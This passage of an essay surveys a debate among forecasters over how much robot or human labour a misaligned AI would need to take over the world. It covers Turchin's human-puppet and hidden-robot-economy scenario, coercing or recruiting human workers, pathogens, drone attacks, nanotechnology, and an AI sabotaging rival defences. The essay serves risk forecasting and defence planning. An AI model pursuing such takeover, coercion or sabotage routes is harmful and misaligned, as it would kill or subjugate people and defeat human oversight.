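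Cotra replied first that AI companies badly want more chips, so they have good reason to train AI on exactly these jobs before any crisis. Her second reply was that a sufficiently intelligent AI could learn the remaining jobs from textbooks and experiments, though it would do each one badly at first. Lee accepted that companies will try to automate the work but doubted that a chip plant would run much faster without its staff. Both of Cotra's replies are plausible for chip plants, where the profits are large. They are weaker for the thousands of minor suppliers that, as Collier pointed out, nobody is in a hurry to automate. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to do the work at those suppliers.

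Cotra and Lee disagree most clearly about how many people an AI would still need once automation was nearly complete. Cotra thinks a few thousand could be enough to fill the gaps left by millions of robots. Lee thinks it would take far more, because the gaps are scattered across the world. If the AI needs ore from a mine in Chile, someone has to be at that mine to do the 1% of the work the robots can't. He isn't sure whether the total would be millions or hundreds of millions.

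Cotra guesses that today's AI systems need tens of millions of people, and Lee agrees, though neither has a count. Cotra would like someone to map the whole chain from mines to data centres and track the number over time. The number matters for takeover because an AI could coerce or recruit the people it needed if there were only a thousand, but would have to govern something like a country if there were tens of millions. If Lee is right, Clymer's U3 would have to govern in this way, since it would need a sizeable share of its 240 million survivors.

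### Machines without arms or legs

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, thinks it is wrong to expect humanoids to take over factory jobs. In *Toward deep automation*, an AI Prospects article written before *AI 2027* appeared, he calls humanoids "needlessly costly, clumsy, and slow" for mass production. One robotic hand cost €110,000 in 2022.

Drexler asks readers to imagine a product that takes 1,000 motions to make. A factory could use 1,000 general-purpose robots working in parallel, or a production line of 1,000 simple devices, each making a single motion. If a device costs a hundredth as much as a robot and works ten times as fast, the line makes 1,000 times as much for the same money. Such lines are expensive to design, but he expects AI to remove that obstacle by designing the machines and programming the tools that make their parts.

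His objection applies more to Laine's worker equivalents and Sable's androids than to *AI 2027*, which counts immobile machine tools among its robots. But Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten, also expects superintelligences to start with humanoid workers, automated laboratories and 3D printers. In Drexler's view, enormous industrial power could exist with few humanoids.

Drexler allows that humanoids may be useful for varied work in places built for people. He considers such work unimportant to automation because it is infrequent, and he assumes that human labour will be available when necessary. An AI that has killed everyone can't rely on human labour as a company can. It would need a robot for each job of the kind Lee worries about, such as climbing a telephone pole or crawling under a floor to mend a cable, even if it used that robot only twice a year.

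### Does a takeover need robots at all?

Alexey Turchin, who writes about risks to human survival, argues in *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* that an AI can rule a world without humans only if it has machines that work without them. In one scenario he describes, an AI that is not superintelligent takes over a country through a human puppet, builds a robot economy there in about a year, and then attacks everyone else with diseases, nuclear weapons and drones. The humanoid robots in this scenario operate machinery and don't fight.

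Turchin says that this robot economy must become about as large as the present world economy, and that it should be underground to avoid attack. He allows one year for this, which is too short if output doubles once a year, as the growth models estimate. At that rate, a country with a sixteenth of the world's output would need four years to match the whole. Turchin admits that hiding such an economy "could be difficult", and it would probably be very difficult.

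He also points out that an AI could do without robots if it didn't mind perishing with humanity, or if it enslaved people instead of killing them. Lee thinks willing people with cameras and earpieces could sustain an AI-run society at least a decade before robots could, though he hopes people would refuse.

An AI might also use nanotechnology instead of ordinary robots. Turchin considers this the best option because tiny self-copying machines would be hard to detect and might take only weeks to develop. Cotra, who also takes the idea seriously, imagines superintelligent systems directing laboratory work until they have small, partly biological machines that reproduce. Lee thinks this could take decades even with very capable AI. Apart from living things, there is no working example that could settle the disagreement.

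The number of robots worth worrying about depends heavily on the route:

| Route | What the AI needs | Robots that matter |
|---|---|---|
| Robot economy, Turchin | Industry as large as today's world economy | Probably hundreds of millions |
| Robots, Cotra | Enough industry for a reasonably large AI population | Millions |
| Robots, Lee | Replacements for people almost everywhere | 100 million to a billion humanoids |
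| Specialised machinery, Drexler | Production lines designed by AI | Few humanoids, many simple machines |
| Nanotechnology | A laboratory and time to experiment | A few, or none if people do the work |
| Human helpers, Lee | Probably tens of millions of obedient people | None |

The hundreds of millions for Turchin assume that each robot replaces several of the billions of people who do physical work.

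### Defenders with the same technology

In his essay *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin (2025) accepts the scenario's technology but objects that only the attacker seems to benefit from it. He points out that the scenario includes cures for cancer and ageing by 2029, yet its people are helpless against a disease a year later. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover fields with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can put air filters and sensors in buildings.

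He estimates that cleaner air could cut the spread of an airborne disease fourfold, immediate detection threefold and stronger immune systems 1.5-fold, for a combined 18-fold reduction. He puts the overall reduction at 10- to 20-fold and says this would stop even measles. A 20-fold reduction probably would, but a 10-fold one might not, because each person with measles infects roughly 12 to 18 others in a population without immunity.

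These defences would leave far more people for the drones to kill than the few survivors in *AI 2027*. If a tenth of humanity survived the disease, killing the remaining 800 million people would take 800 million drones at one each, or 5.6 billion at Ukraine's rate of about seven per casualty. Buterin admits his medical defences wouldn't stop mosquito-sized killer drones, but he finds it easier to imagine how people could defend against those. He also thinks an AI with a powerful position to lose might not attack if the attack had a good chance of partly failing.

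His argument fails if the AI already controls everyone's security, can disable it by hacking or can persuade people that they don't need it. In *AI 2027*, at least the first of these is true, because the American and Chinese systems have merged into Consensus-1.

Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, replied the next day on the forum LessWrong. He agrees that a friendly rival AI could block any particular attack with enough preparation, but he expects power to be too concentrated by then and fears that a friendly AI six months behind would lose. He would be more hopeful if several American companies were within three months of the frontier and at least one of them had a trustworthy AI. He doubts this will happen, because making an AI trustworthy would probably delay a company by more than three months.

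Tom Davidson replied that six months seemed fine, given that it would take years to roll out the physical infrastructure for a takeover. A six-month lead gives the leader about 1.4 times as many robots as its rival if robot production doubles every year, but eight times as many if it doubles every two months. Slower growth therefore helps the defenders, though not much against Kokotajlo's other worry, that the stronger AI would sabotage the defences or think of an attack that nobody had prepared for.

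Kokotajlo also conceded that a real conflict would probably be more like "a messy war" than the quick massacre in *AI 2027*, and that the team had been under pressure to keep the story simple and short. He still expects humans to lose such a war, but it would use up far more machines than a massacre.

### Forecasts that can fail soon

Bhamidipaty and colleagues plot published forecasts of household and general-purpose robots and find them overoptimistic so far. In 1983 a Wall Street analyst said the real market for personal robots was ten years away. In 2005 a South Korean minister predicted a robot in every Korean household by 2020. Cotra's ten-year forecast looks uncomfortably similar, although the earlier forecasters had no software that could learn a new task from five practice attempts.

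Playground's projection can be tested much sooner. If progress continues at the pace since September, by late 2027 the best system will complete nine in ten of the hardest tasks on a leading test with real robots, within minutes and for about $12 each. At five minutes a task, the cost would be $144 an hour, about seven times the wage of an American manual worker. Even an AI that didn't care about money would have to find the computing power for millions of such robots.

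Cotra would push her date back if general-purpose robotics stagnated over the next couple of years. She also wants to see graphs of how fast robot hands improve and how many humanoids companies make. Lee will watch the number of humanoids, their abilities, cost and ease of repair. He said a rapid rise in numbers would be a sign that he was wrong, even if the robots weren't very good. Humanoid shipments are already rising rapidly, but Lee's doubts are about robots that replace workers, and few of the humanoids sold this year do that.
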